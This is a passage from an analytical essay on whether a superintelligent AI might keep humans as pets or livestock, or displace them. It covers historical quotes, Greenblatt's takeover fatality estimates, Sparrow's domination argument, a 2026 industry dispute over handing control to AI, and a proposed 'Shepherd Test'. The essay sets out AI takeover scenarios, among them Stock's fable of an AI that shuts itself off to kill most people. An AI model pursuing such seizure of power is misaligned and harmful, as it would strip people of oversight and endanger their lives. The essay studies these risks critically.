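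This would preserve human control rather than create a new peer. Unlike the other routes, it doesn't require people to bargain with something much more intelligent than they are, but they would have to agree with one another. A company or country that broke the agreement could gain an enormous advantage, at least until it lost control of its system.

It may also be hard to keep narrow systems narrow. Today's leading models are useful largely because one system can write software, read contracts and answer questions about chemistry. If a company connected separate systems that were superhuman at chemistry, programming and negotiation, it might end up with a quite general system without intending to.

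## What would it take for humans to be kept as pets, and would that be a good outcome?

Humans could become the pets of a superintelligence if it could override them, valued them for their own sake and needed few resources to keep them. They might live long and comfortable lives, but they would depend entirely on its goodwill. Philosophers disagree about how bad this dependence would be if the goodwill were permanent.

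### Minsky's pets and Shannon's dogs

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) introduced readers of *Life* magazine to a robot that could push a ramp up to a platform, climb it and knock off a block. It also quoted Minsky's forecast that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky's remark about pets comes near the end, after a passage about computers that run a country's economy or its nuclear defences. Darrach wondered why nobody would unplug such a computer, and Minsky answered that this would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

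Minsky later complained that Darrach had misquoted him. Historians usually mention the complaint in connection with the forecast, so it is unclear whether he also disowned the remark about pets. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Minsky predicted in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which, like Darrach's version, implies that people would be lucky to become pets.

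Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a friendlier comparison. When Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, Shannon said he could, very easily, and pictured a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". He had said "I am rooting for machines" earlier in the interview, when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him.

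TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* joins the two answers, which makes it sound as if Shannon was looking forward to humanity's demotion. *Omni* magazine printed the interview in a slightly different form, so the mistake may be older than TechRadar's article.

Neither man explained why the machines would want pets.

### Why keep a human?

Power over people doesn't give an AI any reason to keep them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans with horses, which survive because some people like them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over most of their work. Many of the remaining horses had owners who valued them for more than their labour.

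For people to survive in the same way, an AI would have to prefer them to anything else it could make with the same resources. This condition is hard to meet, because an AI that enjoyed conversation could probably build a better conversationalist than any human, and one that liked watching intelligent creatures solve problems could design creatures that were more fun to watch. A dog owner who only wants a lively companion might replace an old dog with a puppy, but an owner who loves that particular dog would keep it.

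The dog also has to be affordable. Many owners give up pets they love when they lose their homes or can't pay the vet. How much an AI would have to care about people to keep them therefore depends on the resources they would need.

### How little care would be enough?

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that it might take very little for an AI to spare humans. Greenblatt expects that an AI with all the power and no motive for keeping people alive would kill everybody, probably as a side effect of building industry on an enormous scale, for example by boiling the oceans. But he thinks that sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

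The universe is so large that a short delay costs an AI almost nothing in proportion. Because space is expanding, each year of waiting puts roughly one in every few billion reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. Greenblatt puts the total price of keeping people alive at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use. An AI that acts consistently on its values will pay it if

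w > c

where w is the value it places on keeping people, as a share of everything it could hope to achieve, and c is the share it gives up by doing so. If c is a billionth, w can be tiny. For a household with an income of $50,000, a billionth comes to a two-hundredth of a cent a year.

A billionth of the reachable universe still contains a lot of stars, though. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's essay expects that an AI would spare people if it lost one point for every person it killed and gained a thousand points for every star it used. But this AI would value all eight billion people only as much as eight million stars. A large galaxy has a hundred billion stars or more, so the AI would let everyone die if saving them meant giving up even one such galaxy.

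So an AI could be willing to sacrifice millions of stars for people and still not care about them enough. The argument works much better for an AI that values each extra galaxy less the more galaxies it has, just as an extra dollar matters less to a rich person.

Greenblatt lists other ways in which an AI's slight care for people could fail to protect them. An impatient AI might think that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect people. Or an AI might never get around to protecting them. He notes that people and organisations are very bad at looking after priorities that are both tiny and unrelated to the rest of what they do.

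Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which makes it about 70% likely that such a motive exists and is enough. The reader who imagined the AI with the stars puts the chance of even slight care at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, lowers his 70% to 10%.

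The reader's main reason is that it is difficult to make an AI care about people in the right way, and developers who managed it would probably have managed to prevent a takeover too. That is a good reason to doubt the 85%, though perhaps not to go as low as 10%. Developers might instil some care for people but still fail to prevent a takeover, just as human parents often pass on some of their values to children who reject their authority.

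Greenblatt also suggests that an AI might keep humans alive because other powerful beings, such as aliens it meets later, might reward it for having done so. By the definitions used here, this would be a cattle outcome even if the people lived like pets, because the AI would be keeping them for the reward.

### Care for what, exactly?

Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* traces his long, unresolved argument about this with Soares and Yudkowsky.

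In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a few humanlike values wouldn't necessarily give humans a small share of a good future, because its other values would affect how it treated them. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat other insects alive. An AI that loved humanity might likewise want to change some things about humans.

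Suppose a superintelligent AI gave a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it could grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it could decide that nearly all living things count as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't predicting any of these outcomes, and they expect the real one to be stranger.

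This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them good lives. It is a weaker objection to Greenblatt's argument about survival, because in several of the examples people are alive but miserable, trapped or ruled by a dictator. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep everybody in a shelter. He also counts the worst edits to people as deaths, because he includes any case where an AI drastically changes somebody without their informed consent.

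His estimates assume that AIs have gone badly against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power.

| Cause of death | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | About 30% on average | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if the expansion doesn't kill everyone | About 25% on average | 5% |

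Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and the figures are guesses. They are still useful for finding where people disagree, since someone who accepts everything except the 85% will end up far more pessimistic than he is.

The table also shows why caring a little about people isn't enough to make an AI a good owner. An AI might prefer, other things being equal, that people lived, and still kill billions of them to make its takeover safer, just as a driver who wouldn't hurt a stray dog for fun may still run one over to avoid a crash. Greenblatt thinks only a strong motive would do much to reduce the number of people killed.

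### What owners do to pets they love

A more intelligent species can harm animals even when it loves them, as dog breeding shows. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads that most litters need a caesarean, and such flat faces that many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Most people who buy these dogs adore them and find their faces cute, but the dogs have no say in how they are bred. An AI that was fond of some human trait, such as cheerfulness or gratitude, could breed humans for it, and after enough generations its pets might be as different from us as a pug is from a wolf.

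Owners also decide whether their pets reproduce. American owners have most of their dogs neutered, often to avoid puppies that nobody would take in. Norway generally forbids neutering a healthy dog without a good reason, so people who care about dogs disagree about whether neutering is part of caring for them. An AI that loved the people alive now might similarly not want any more of them, and it could keep all eight billion happy for the rest of their lives without letting them have children.

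Pets also live with varying degrees of confinement. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) describes his two dogs, which have good food, excellent healthcare and plenty of affection in a home that he designs and controls. He compares several kinds of pet as models of life with AI. A cat can ignore people and go out hunting at night. A reptile has choices, but only inside an enclosure somebody else planned. A caged bird is safe but can't use most of its abilities, and a fish stays healthy only while somebody keeps its tank running.

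Jones asks which of these lives people would choose. Most would presumably choose the cat's. But the cat can go out at night only because of a cat flap fitted by someone who can also lock it.

Jones is mainly worried about technology that people already use, such as sensors that monitor older people at home, learn their routines and call for help if they fall. Families often install these out of love. He prefers designs that show older people their own data and let them decide how to respond. An AI could also inform people and let them decide, and it would be a much better owner if it counted their freedom to run their own lives as part of their welfare. People can also tell an AI what they want in more detail than a dog can tell its owner.

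Finally, owners have their pets put down. Usually the animal is suffering and the owner is heartbroken, but some owners do it because treatment costs too much or because the dog bites. American shelters put down roughly 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024, including many former pets. Vets generally regard a painless death as a kindness to an animal in great pain and provide it without the animal's consent, but most people would want an AI to ask them before ending their lives.

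### A kind owner is still an owner

Suppose an AI did none of this. It cured diseases, kept the peace and interfered in people's lives only when it was good for them. Sparrow argues that people still wouldn't be free. He takes Pettit's definition of domination, which has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it could interfere with the other if it chose to
2. its interference would be arbitrary
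3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party alone decides whether to interfere, and nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. In a well-run democracy, tax inspectors interfere in people's lives without dominating them, because people can challenge their taxes and vote out the government. A slave with a kind master may suffer no interference at all, but still isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

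Sparrow then applies this to a superintelligence, which could interfere in nearly any choice people make. If it is as capable as both its critics and admirers expect, people couldn't stop it, so it alone would decide whether to interfere. Kindness would affect how it used this power but wouldn't reduce it, so the superintelligence would dominate people however friendly it was. Sparrow concludes that a real risk of creating one is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

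An AI that consulted people before acting would be better, but Sparrow doesn't think that would be enough. If the AI stopped listening, nobody could overthrow it the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without bowing or flattering, because each is secure against the other's power. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and worrying about its reaction would make it hard for them to plan.

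The eyeball test is less convincing than the rest of the argument because it works only if people have an accurate sense of their standing. Dogs gaze happily into their owners' eyes for minutes at a time even though their owners control them, and a superintelligence could be very good at putting people at ease too.

### Is domination worse than death?

One reply is that welfare matters more than status. Many people would rather be a happy pet than die of cancer at 40. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that they should see this as a threat and not a promise. Small children also live under their parents' power, and most people don't think of that as a tragedy, though childhood is temporary.

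A related argument is that groups often lose power without being worse off. European aristocrats lost much of theirs after the Industrial Revolution, and few of their descendants would give up antibiotics to get it back. But the aristocrats became citizens with the same rights as their neighbours, and nobody gained the power over them that they had once held over their tenants. Their case shows that losing power over others can be harmless, but being ruled is much harder to accept.

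The welfare argument is strongest when the alternative is death, but until somebody builds a superintelligence, people can also choose not to build one. If a takeover killed half of all people, as Greenblatt expects on average, the survivors' lives would have to be more than twice as good as life today for the risk to be worth taking, even for somebody who didn't mind being a pet. Welfare can therefore justify accepting an AI that is reliably kind, but it is a poor reason to risk building one that might not be.

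One could also accept Pettit's idea of freedom but deny that every friendly AI would violate it, since designers might make an AI that was unable to want to harm people. Sparrow answers that the AI could still harm people if it did want to, so they would remain at its mercy. He thinks people would be free only if the AI couldn't act against their interests at all, presumably because it could never come to want to. He doubts that designers could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a mind with such a limit would be an agent.

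By the looser standard, almost everybody dominates somebody. A husband could smother his wife in her sleep, and she could do the same to him. Law and punishment deter a few such murders, but most couples are safe because neither person wants to kill the other. Few people would call the wife unfree just because her husband could kill her. So a reliable enough motive does seem to make a difference to whether someone is free.

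Sparrow's better objection to fixed motives is that they might be wrong, and people couldn't argue an AI out of a view it couldn't change. This objection is much weaker against an AI whose fixed motive is to stop when people tell it to. People would still depend on its wish to obey, but they could challenge what it did, and Pettit thinks the power to challenge decisions is what makes government compatible with freedom.

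People already live under powers they can't resist. Nobody can personally stop a nuclear war, and hundreds of millions of people live in dictatorships. Many of them fall in love, raise children and are glad to be alive, so domination doesn't make a life worthless. But one more dominating power could still do harm. Dictators die, and they need soldiers who may one day refuse to shoot, while a superintelligence might have neither weakness.

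Many religious people believe they live under an all-powerful being, and some proudly call themselves its servants. But they also tend to believe the being can't do wrong, and nobody has much reason to believe that about an AI that a company trained.

Sparrow's argument is convincing about what people would lose as pets, but it doesn't show that they would lose more than they gained. It also applies only if people couldn't regain their power. Hume thought that creatures too weak to resist could hope only for gentle treatment, so he would probably have agreed about the loss. Hinton's hope for a motherly AI depends on gentle treatment being enough.

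### The dispute of November 2026

By autumn 2026, people at the leading AI companies were arguing about this in public. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports an October lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that much of the industry expected AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. He said people held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

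*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes somebody like this, a person building AI at one of the big laboratories who said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't "my preferred outcome" but was much better than everybody dying. This is the welfare argument again, and it depends on the person's belief that nobody can stop superintelligence now.

Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by Axios on November 25, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to people familiar with the company's internal discussions. These employees reasoned that once an AI could demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this with self-driving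 cars, which they said people should let drive once the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

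Leaders of rival companies had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Elon Musk has long been more resigned, and recently repeated his view that superintelligence would make people "like pet Labradors".

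Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that greater efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He argued that an autocracy might decide things faster than a democracy, but that this wouldn't justify giving up self-government. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

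Amodei mainly distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a particular task from beginning to end. According to Mills's second report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), his examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought automating them would often be desirable and would save many lives, but he accepted that people might need to limit AI's role in building more powerful AI. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

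The companies disagree less than the quotations suggest. All of them sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and none of their leaders publicly advocates government by AI. Amodei's distinction also holds in simple cases. For example, a patient who lets an AI design her cancer drug hasn't given it any power over how she votes.

It gets harder to apply when a task affects everybody. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in humans, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Distributing a country's resources is a large part of what its government does, even if we call it a task.

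Pettit's idea of domination suggests that it is better to draw the line at whether people can take back control of a decision. If voters let an AI set interest rates for a year and can then return the job to the central bank, the AI is working for them. If they can't, it is governing them, however well it sets rates.

People can also lose that power without deliberately giving it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Nobody can sensibly challenge a decision they don't understand. Similarly, a city that lets AI drive all its cars could vote to bring back human drivers, but this would work only if enough residents still knew how to drive.

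## What would it take for humans to be used as cattle?

A superintelligence would have reason to use humans as cattle if it could override them, didn't value them for their own sake, and had no easier way to get what they supply. The last condition probably wouldn't hold for long, because a system able to overpower people would probably soon learn to do without them. Humans being used as cattle is most plausible while AI can overpower them but still depends on their labor and institutions.

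### Butler's horses and Warwick's camps

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a half-joking letter to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He predicted that machines would surpass people, who would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off that way. He wrote that farmers on the whole treat their animals kindly. Machines would have the same reason to treat people kindly, he argued, because they would need people to feed and repair them, deliver their young and turn their dead into new machines.

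Butler also saw that this reason would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves and no longer depended on people for the survival of their species. He noticed that people were eager to help machines reach that point. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. In Butler's *Erewhon*, a fictional author complains that many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they expect to be comfortable.

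Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, expected much harsher masters. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), he told readers to prepare for slavery, "with human farms and maybe even human pets". The paperback edition of his book *March of the Machines*, which Fehlinger (1999) quoted at length on a mailing list, describes a 2050 in which machines keep people as labourers because they can follow simple orders and climb into awkward places. The machines castrate them and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers start at 12, work almost 16 hours a day, and are usually worn out and incinerated at 27 or 28.

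Butler and Warwick disagree less than it seems, because in both accounts the machines look after people only as well as they need to for their own purposes. Butler's machines need people to repair them and help them reproduce, and people do this work better when they are content. Warwick's machines need physical labour, which they can get from people who are cold and miserable.

Yuval Noah Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) compares people who produce data with dairy cows. Breeders have made cows that give enormous amounts of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors. Harari argues that technology companies are now creating tame humans who produce enormous amounts of data but never develop most of their potential. The farmers in this comparison are other people, though. Harari fears AI because he expects it to obey its owners.

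### What a herd has to earn

A pet can cost its owner money for fifteen years without doing anything useful. A farmer who ran a whole herd on those terms would go bankrupt, so whether a system keeps humans as cattle comes down to a sum. Let v be the value to the system of what a person supplies, k the cost of keeping that person, and s the cost of getting the same thing from the cheapest substitute. Keeping the person pays only if

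k < v and k < s

Here k covers food and guards, and also whatever else the system could have done with the same land and energy.

A farmer will keep using animals only if they cost less than the alternatives, as well as less than their work is worth. Suppose a team of mules can plough a field for $10 and the ploughing is worth $50 to the farmer. Once a tractor can do the job for $5, the farmer has no more use for the mules, even though the ploughing is still worth $50.

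### People as batteries

In *The Matrix*, intelligent computers take over and use humans as living batteries (Salon, 1999). This is probably the most famous depiction of humans as cattle, but it fails the test by a wide margin.

A person eats 2,000 to 3,000 kilocalories a day. Lecture notes from the University of California, UC San Diego's *The Human Machine* (2016), convert this to 100 to 150 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, and lukewarm heat is a poor source of electricity. An engine running between a body at 37°C (310 kelvin) and a room at 20°C (293 kelvin) can convert at most this fraction of the heat:

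1 − 293/310 ≈ 5.5%

A person living on 100 watts of food could supply about 5.5 watts of electricity, enough for a small LED bulb. All eight billion people together would supply about 44 gigawatts, a little over 1% of the electricity the world uses now.

Burning a person's food in an ordinary power station would generate around 35 watts of electricity, six times as much as using the person as a battery. If the machines replaced farming with solar panels, one person's share of the world's cropland could generate about 20 kilowatts, as much as some 3,600 human batteries.

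The astronomer and novelist Mike Brotherton makes the same objection to the film's details. Machines that fed only the dead to the living would soon run out of people, because each person could eat only one other person in a lifetime. The film also mentions a form of fusion, but Brotherton (2009) points out that machines with enough fusion power to grow food could use that power directly.

### Data and experiments

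Harari's comparison works better, because data about people can come only from people. Companies already profit from this data. They give away email and entertainment in return for people's attention, which they resell, and information about those people, which Harari thinks is worth more.

Human knowledge in general is easier to replace. Harari describes how AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It then won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion with access to centuries of human experience, and drew the rest. Self-play works less well in areas where no rules determine the winner, but an AI could run its own experiments there.

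No machine can learn from self-play which advertisement will persuade a retired teacher in Ohio to change her car insurance. That information is valuable to somebody who wants her money, her vote or her happiness. An AI that wanted none of these would have no use for it, and wouldn't keep a billion people alive to learn their preferences. So data could make humans worth keeping only as long as the AI valued them for another reason.

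Experiments would also give an AI little reason to keep humans in large numbers. People keep laboratory mice mainly to develop treatments for people, but an AI wouldn't need human medicine unless it already had humans to keep healthy. It might be curious about how evolved minds work, perhaps to predict how aliens would behave. For that it would need some human subjects, but far fewer than eight billion, since even large drug trials use only a few tens of thousands.

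The uses that would last longest are those that require real humans. Greenblatt suggests that aliens might reward an AI for having spared humanity, and keeping convincing robots instead wouldn't earn that reward. An AI could also hold people hostage to win concessions from another AI that cared about people. But these uses require few humans, and each depends on someone powerful caring about them.

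### Labour while it lasts

Labour is the strongest candidate for what AI could use humans for, since AI now depends on a great deal of it. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, Gregory Stock imagines a fairly dim AI deciding how to enslave humanity. Its plan, which Stock jokes that people are already following, is to persuade them to build power stations, chip factories and data centres, dig up rare earths, carry phones that monitor them and hand over control of their weapons, and to make them think this was their own idea.

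The servants in this story need little upkeep because they feed, house and motivate themselves. Warwick's camps are much less efficient. The machines there feed each child for 12 years to get about 16 years of work, whereas a robot can work as soon as it is built. They also have to guard the camps, and they lose whatever the labourers could have contributed by thinking. A clever farmer of humans would probably leave them in their homes, pay them and allow them to criticise the government.

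To have reason to breed labourers, an AI would also have to expect to need human muscle for a quarter of a century. If it expected robots to take over in ten years, it would use the adults already alive and might not breed another generation.

AI might depend on people's institutions as well as their labor. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. A system strong enough to override people could ignore such laws, but it might be easier to leave courts, banks and ministries running and control the people in them. The British ruled India in much this way, through Indian clerks and soldiers.

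An AI's dependence on human workers would also give those workers some power over it. Harari notes that in the twentieth century working people turned their importance to the economy into political power. Unlike cows, chip engineers can go on strike. An AI that needed them would have to frighten them, fool them or bargain with them, and bargaining would be partway to treating them as peers.

The cattle outcome therefore requires an unusual AI, one that can break a strike by human workers but can't replace them. That could happen if AI became very good at persuasion, hacking and planning while robots were still clumsy. It would then be in the period Butler described, when machines still depend on humans. It would have a strong reason to end that period, because resentful workers would always pose some risk to it.

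### What happened to the horses

Horses went through this with humans. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by about 89% between 1918 and 1960, according to figures in Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), an economic history of the tractor.

Railways increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Even tractors didn't replace them at once, because early models were too big to weed between rows of growing crops. Farmers kept horses for the lighter jobs, and in 1945 a quarter of American farms had both a tractor and horses. Harari describes a similar stage in chess, when teams of humans and computers beat computers alone. After some years, the human partners stopped adding anything. The present demand for electricians to wire data centres is therefore weak evidence of how useful people will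 be to AI later.

Farmers gave up their horses because of the calculation above. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, cites a study in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. A horse also ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Most farmers had nothing against horses but had better uses for that land. Feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 and only five million by 1960.

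Much of the decline probably happened because farmers raised fewer foals. The total number of animals peaked in 1918, but the number old enough to work (aged three or over) kept rising until 1923. Csorba reports that about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958 were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

The number of horses has partly recovered since. Olmstead and Rhode mention a 1999 count of 5.3 million, almost all kept for recreation, so horses have largely moved from our category of cattle to that of pets. If the human population fell by the same proportion as farm horses did, it would shrink from eight billion to about 900 million.

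The comparison with horses is limited because people today can own land, learn new trades and influence which machines get built. Horses had none of these advantages when tractors replaced them. However, a system that could override people could take away their land and their influence.

### Livestock and wild mammals

Livestock outweigh wild mammals by about 14 to one, which at first sight suggests that being farmed is normal for animals under human rule. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, compared living things by the weight of carbon in their bodies. Their figures for mammals, as quoted by Kull (2019) in *Statistics to open your eyes*, are about 0.1 billion tonnes for livestock, 0.06 billion for humans and 0.007 billion for all wild mammals.

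Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed count in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, using whole-body mass, including water.

| Mammals | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |

The estimates for wild animals are uncertain. Wild land mammals could weigh from 13 to 38 million tonnes in total, but even the highest value is a small fraction of the weight of livestock.

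The change has been fast. A later study led by Greenspoon, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. That combined weight is now about 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works, puts the remaining wild mammals at about 60 million. Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that many people who cite such figures ignore how uncertain the starting point is.

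By weight, the typical mammal under human rule is a farm animal, but people have domesticated at most a few dozen of the roughly 6,500 mammal species. Cattle, pigs, sheep and a few others account for nearly all the growth, while most other species have lost habitat. So if all we knew about a species was that a more capable one had taken over, we should guess that it would lose its habitat.

Being useful to people hasn't always protected animals. Whales were useful for lamp oil, but nobody could farm them, so whalers killed wild ones. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates that marine mammal biomass has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, despite some recent recovery. An AI that needed to take something from people only once, such as a detailed scan of their brains, would have no more reason to keep them alive afterwards than whalers had to spare whales.

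Cattle have benefited, in a sense, from people's limited knowledge of chemistry, because until recently people could turn grass into milk only by feeding it to cows. A superintelligence would be much better at finding other ways to get what it wanted, so it would have less reason to use humans as cattle.

### Displacement

This is the main reason some authors expect AI to displace humans rather than farm them. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could survive an AI takeover only by staying useful or being loved. They rule out usefulness because a superintelligence could rearrange the matter and energy in human bodies, and in whatever sustains them, into something that served it better.

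Their argument that "we can't stay useful" is strong for the long run but too quick for the first years, when an AI might need millions of people to keep its power stations running. The argument also makes people's survival depend entirely on whether the AI cares about them, and even slight care might be enough if sparing them takes as few resources as Greenblatt thinks.

Displacement is also the easiest outcome to bring about, because it requires neither the affection needed to keep a pet nor the management needed to keep a herd. A builder who drains a pond can displace the newts living there without thinking about them.

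Stock doubts that AI would compete with people for land, arguing that machines work poorly around water and would do best in a cold vacuum. This is only slightly reassuring. Space has plenty of sunlight, but a vacuum is a good insulator, as in a thermos flask, so machines there can shed heat only by radiating it. An AI would also start on Earth, where all the factories and most of the accessible raw materials are. It might well move to space eventually, but it could use up much of Earth first.

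He also sketches how an AI might dispose of its servants, although he doesn't believe in such scenarios. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots able to do every job and came to rely on AI for food, heat, water and company. Then it would switch itself off. In his telling, 95% of people would be dead within months, and the machines would restart and take over a nearly undamaged world. The plan is more a fable than a forecast, but it gives a plausible order of stages, in which people are first indispensable to the AI, then convenient, and finally an obstacle.

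### When farming would be worse than extinction

Extinction ends everything good in human life along with everything bad. A cattle outcome could be worse if the lives in it contained so much suffering that the people living them would have been better off not being born. Suppose a herd of N people lives for T years and each year of life has an average value of u, where zero is the value of not existing. The total is then

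N × T × u

A bigger herd and a longer future make the outcome better if u is positive and worse if it is negative. In the negative case, a system that was good at keeping its herd alive could do far more harm than one that killed everybody in a week.

Butler thought u was positive for livestock. He wrote that eating meat had undoubtedly added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away, presumably because most of them would otherwise never have lived. That was easier to believe of sheep on a farm in the 1860s than it is of chickens in a modern shed. Breeders have made chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and farmers still make money from them because lameness doesn't reduce their weight.

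How bad this would be for the humans depends on whether their suffering is useful to the AI. The machines in Warwick's scenario remove depression because it interferes with work, and an AI with better methods might produce labourers who were sincerely cheerful. It is hard to argue that such labourers would be better off dead, although Harari would call them downgraded and many people would find the idea horrible. But suffering can also be useful. Slaveholders used pain to make people work, and a captor may get more by hurting hostages. The hostage case is the most worrying, since the AI would gain from the suffering itself and no more efficient substitute for real people would exist.

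A cattle outcome worse than extinction would last only if people stayed useful, their misery either benefited the AI or made no difference to it, and they could neither escape nor die. Large numbers of people are unlikely to stay useful for long. Captivity also leaves some chance of recovery, which extinction doesn't. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, for example, freed themselves. So I think this outcome is much less likely than displacement, but it would be a mistake to ignore it, because there is no limit to the total harm, which depends on how many people suffer, for how long and how badly.

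### The Shepherd Test

A test might show in advance what kind of owner an AI would be. *The Shepherd Test* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2026), published in the proceedings of a major AI conference, proposes scoring a powerful system on how it treats weaker ones.

Bouneffouf and colleagues propose an experiment with a household robot that shares a home with three simpler machines. These are a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that malfunctions and a simulated pet that sometimes needs to recharge. The main robot earns points only for how well the household runs, and nobody tells it how to treat the others. It might free the cleaning robot, use the toy to block sunlight, or keep the pet away from its charger. Researchers would then ask the main robot to justify what it did.

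To pass, the robot must score well above 0.5 on using the others for its own ends, controlling them and protecting itself. Its score for care that brings it no direct benefit must fall within a middle range, which Bouneffouf and colleagues call "bounded care". The test gives strange results when we apply it to familiar human characters, all of whom we can assume value their own survival.

| | Use | Control | Care that doesn't pay | Result |
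|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dairy farmer fond of the cows** | High | High | Moderate | Pass |
| **Devoted dog owner** | Low | High | High | Fail |
| **Developer clearing a forest** | Low | Low | None | Fail |

The farmer passes, while the best owner and the worst neighbour both fail. This makes sense if the test is meant to detect an AI that behaves like a dominant species, but not if it is meant to test safety. Yet Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passed would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. An AI can't score high on use and control while refusing to use or control anybody. It might treat humans differently from toy robots, but then its treatment of toy robots would tell us little about how it would treat humans.

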